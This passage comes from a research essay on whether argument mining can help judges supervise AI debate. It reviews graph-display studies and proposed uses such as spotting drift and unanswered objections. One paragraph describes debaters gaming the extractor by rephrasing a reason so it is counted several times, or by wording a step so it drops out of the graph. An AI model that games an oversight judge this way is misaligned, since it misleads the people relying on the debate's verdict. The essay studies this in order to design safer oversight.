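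Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic studied a task closer to the judge's in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*. They randomly assigned 96 people to read arguments either as text alone or as text with a graph, then checked whether the participants' assessments followed formal principles, for example that an argument without attackers is stronger than one under attack. People who saw the graph followed the principles more often.

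A second study, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026), only partly replicated this result. The benefit did not extend to newly added principles. One of these was simple reinstatement, which concerns whether an argument recovers when its attacker is attacked, as A does when F answers E. A judge needs this skill to tell whether a debater has answered an objection. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and people without a graph did better if they drew one. Both studies measured agreement with formal rules, so neither shows whether a graph helps people choose the right answer.

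Vink and colleagues describe how professionals might use GroundWork, a system in which a language model can propose changes to a shared graph but only a person can accept them. In a scenario they wrote, a medical researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. The system adds to the graph an assumption that none of the papers states, that results in mice carry over to people, and marks it as inferred so the researcher can question it. In the trial on patients, tumours responded in 27.7% of those given the drug with an existing treatment and 36.0% of those given the existing treatment alone.

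This is the kind of gap that a judge needs to notice, but the scenario only shows that the system can display it. The test with outsiders consisted of hour-long guided demonstrations for four experts, with no comparison group and no measure of accuracy. The experts found the structure familiar but said it didn't settle how much each piece of evidence should count. A lawyer, for example, gives a supreme court ruling more weight than several lower-court rulings. A consultant also worried about losing control of a process through which they normally come to understand the documents.

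Readers can also dislike detailed graphs. In *ArguLens* (2020), a small study of online discussions about software, two participants found a display that broke arguments into their components the most useful, but four disliked it because it was too complex.

### Five uses in a debate

No published study appears to have used argument mining in a safety debate. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph from the text of a debate and calculates the strength of each argument, but does not use the graph to supervise the debaters. Research on argumentation and research on AI debate have had little contact. The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) dismisses the large literature on argumentation frameworks in one sentence as seeming "less relevant". The uses below are therefore proposals,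 and their value depends on which relation a system must extract and what happens when it gets that relation wrong.

A judge could use a graph to find where two debaters conflict. To build it, a system would need to extract attacks between statements by different speakers, which is hard in a long exchange. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) covers three debates in the European Parliament, the longest of which has 198 arguments. Even if each argument can respond only to earlier ones, there are 19,503 possible links. Experts in EU politics often disagreed about the links, with a Cohen's κ between 0.30 and 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

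A missed conflict can be worse than an invented one, which wastes some of the judge's time. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, whatever both debaters accept counts as true, so a missed attack could lead the judge to treat a disputed claim as agreed. A judge may not need a graph to find conflicts. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs model judges to list every major point of disagreement, with an exact quotation from each side. Anyone can check the quotations, but they don't show whether the list is complete.

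Checking that subclaims support their parent is harder. The system has to identify the support links, whether the subclaims work jointly, and the warrant that connects them to the parent. Even then, it recovers only the support that the debater *claims*, and someone still has to decide whether that support is real. The system can also hide a gap in the argument by adding a link the debater never made, or by filling in a premise the debater never defended without marking it as a guess. Deciding whether the support is real isn't easy even with a correct graph. Ought's participants received subclaims already arranged in trees and still often missed gaps in the argument.

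Drift is probably the easiest problem to catch. The system needs a chain of support links from the current subclaim back to the original claim. In Guan and Hou's sample debate, the leaf claim had no direct connection to the first subclaim, and even a fairly crude system might detect that. A false alarm does little harm if Alice can explain the connection, but missing a case of drift wastes the whole debate because the judge then rules on something irrelevant. The system would also need to detect when a word such as "employment" changes meaning between levels, because every link may still look sound when that happens.

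Dung's rule is well suited to finding unanswered objections because it tracks which attackers have themselves been attacked. The system must extract both the objection and the reply, and connect the reply to the right objection. If it misses F, an honest debater seems to have ignored the factory closure. If it accepts an evasive reply, such as "the factory had been losing money for years", a dishonest debater seems to have dealt with the objection. The map must also include attacks. *Graphionale* (2026), which is about how graphs of model explanations affect people's decisions, includes a prompt for drawing argument maps that allows only support links, so the resulting maps cannot show an unanswered objection.

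An unanswered objection may also be too weak to matter. Dung's rule rejects a claim if even one weak objection has no reply, so a debater could win by raising more objections than the opponent has room to answer. It is therefore safer to give the judge a list of unanswered objections to consider than to decide the debate by that list.

To estimate sensitivity, a system has to extract the aggregation rule as well as the links. Li and colleagues calculate fractional block sensitivity from a rule that everyone has already agreed on. Suppose a conclusion needs all three of its subclaims to be true, so its sensitivity is 3. If the system misreads them as independent reasons, any one of which is enough, it would calculate a sensitivity of 1, which would suggest that one run of the debate is sufficient. But if Bob picks a subclaim at random, he has a one in three chance of finding a single false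 one in each run, and he would need 12 runs to have a 99% chance of finding it.

Mining could still help with shared data, which the protocols that limit sensitivity cannot detect. If 30 of the 66 papers that support parallel movement used the same employment records, one error in the records could remove 30 votes, far more than the 17 needed to break the majority. A system could look for this overlap by extracting the dataset each paper uses. Papers usually name their data, so the dataset should be easier to find than an unstated warrant. If the system missed the overlap, the judge would be no worse off than without the system, provided nobody took finding no overlap as proof that the papers were independent.

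### The case against a mined graph

A model produces the mined graph, so somebody has to check it. Debate can reduce the judge's work to checking a single leaf claim, and having to check 30 links first would undo much of that reduction. The debaters could check the links instead. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that people in public deliberations be allowed to challenge passages that misrepresent them, normally up to three times per round. Debaters have an even stronger reason to object, because a misread link could make them lose the debate. But the paper reports no test results for the proposal, and challenges would not help if neither debater noticed that a premise was missing.

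A system could also report how uncertain it is about the graph. Spaans and Doder give a method for calculating how likely each possible strength of an argument is when it is unclear which arguments and attacks belong in the graph. If there were an 80% chance that F attacks E and a 20% chance that F is irrelevant to E, there would be an 80% chance that A's strength is 0.865 and a 20% chance that it is 0.55. A judge would then know that the verdict depends on how to read F. However, the method needs accurate probabilities, and a system that misunderstands a passage may also be too confident about it.

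Debaters who train against an extractor will learn to tailor their arguments to it. Suppose DF-QuAD decides the verdict and Alice has one reason with a strength of 0.5 for a claim with a base score of 0.5. Her claim scores 0.75. If she rephrases the reason five times and the system counts each version separately, the claim scores 0.98. A system can merge paraphrases, but then she has an incentive to find wordings that it fails to merge. This is judge hacking aimed at the extractor, and it is less of a risk if the graph only directs the judge's attention, although Alice could still gain by phrasing an objectionable step so that the extractor leaves it out of the graph.

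The hardest objection to answer is that debaters can state the structure themselves. Barnes and Christiano's debaters wrote explicit claims and objections, and Guan and Hou's fixed claim types would go further. If Alice has to declare that all three subclaims are necessary, Bob can hold her to it, and she can't blame an extractor for misreading her. Her declaration may be wrong or incomplete, but Bob can attack it like any other claim. For a new debate protocol, requiring debaters to state the structure is simpler and safer than letting them write freely and trying to recover it afterwards.

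### Text that arrives without its structure

Much of what AI systems produce still reaches a judge as free text. The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and in the experiments by Carro and colleagues wrote ordinary prose, and research agents write papers for people to read. This is a good reason to want a way to recover an argument's structure from prose, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a developer who can ask an agent for a paper can usually ask for an argument tree too.

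Argument mining has a clearer role when nobody can ask the author for an argument tree. The 99 papers in the minimum-wage example are one such case, since most of their authors will never write a tree for a judge. Old court rulings and reports by another company's model are others. These writers were also not trying to game the extraction, so that problem largely disappears, although ordinary extraction errors remain.

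A mined graph could also be used to check the structure a debater has declared. Suppose Alice lists the 4% fall and the ten years of parallel movement as two independent reasons, but her prose uses the second to justify drawing a conclusion from the first. A system that detected the mismatch could point the judge to those two sentences. The judge could then decide from the original text whether the reasons are independent, without having to trust the rest of the graph.
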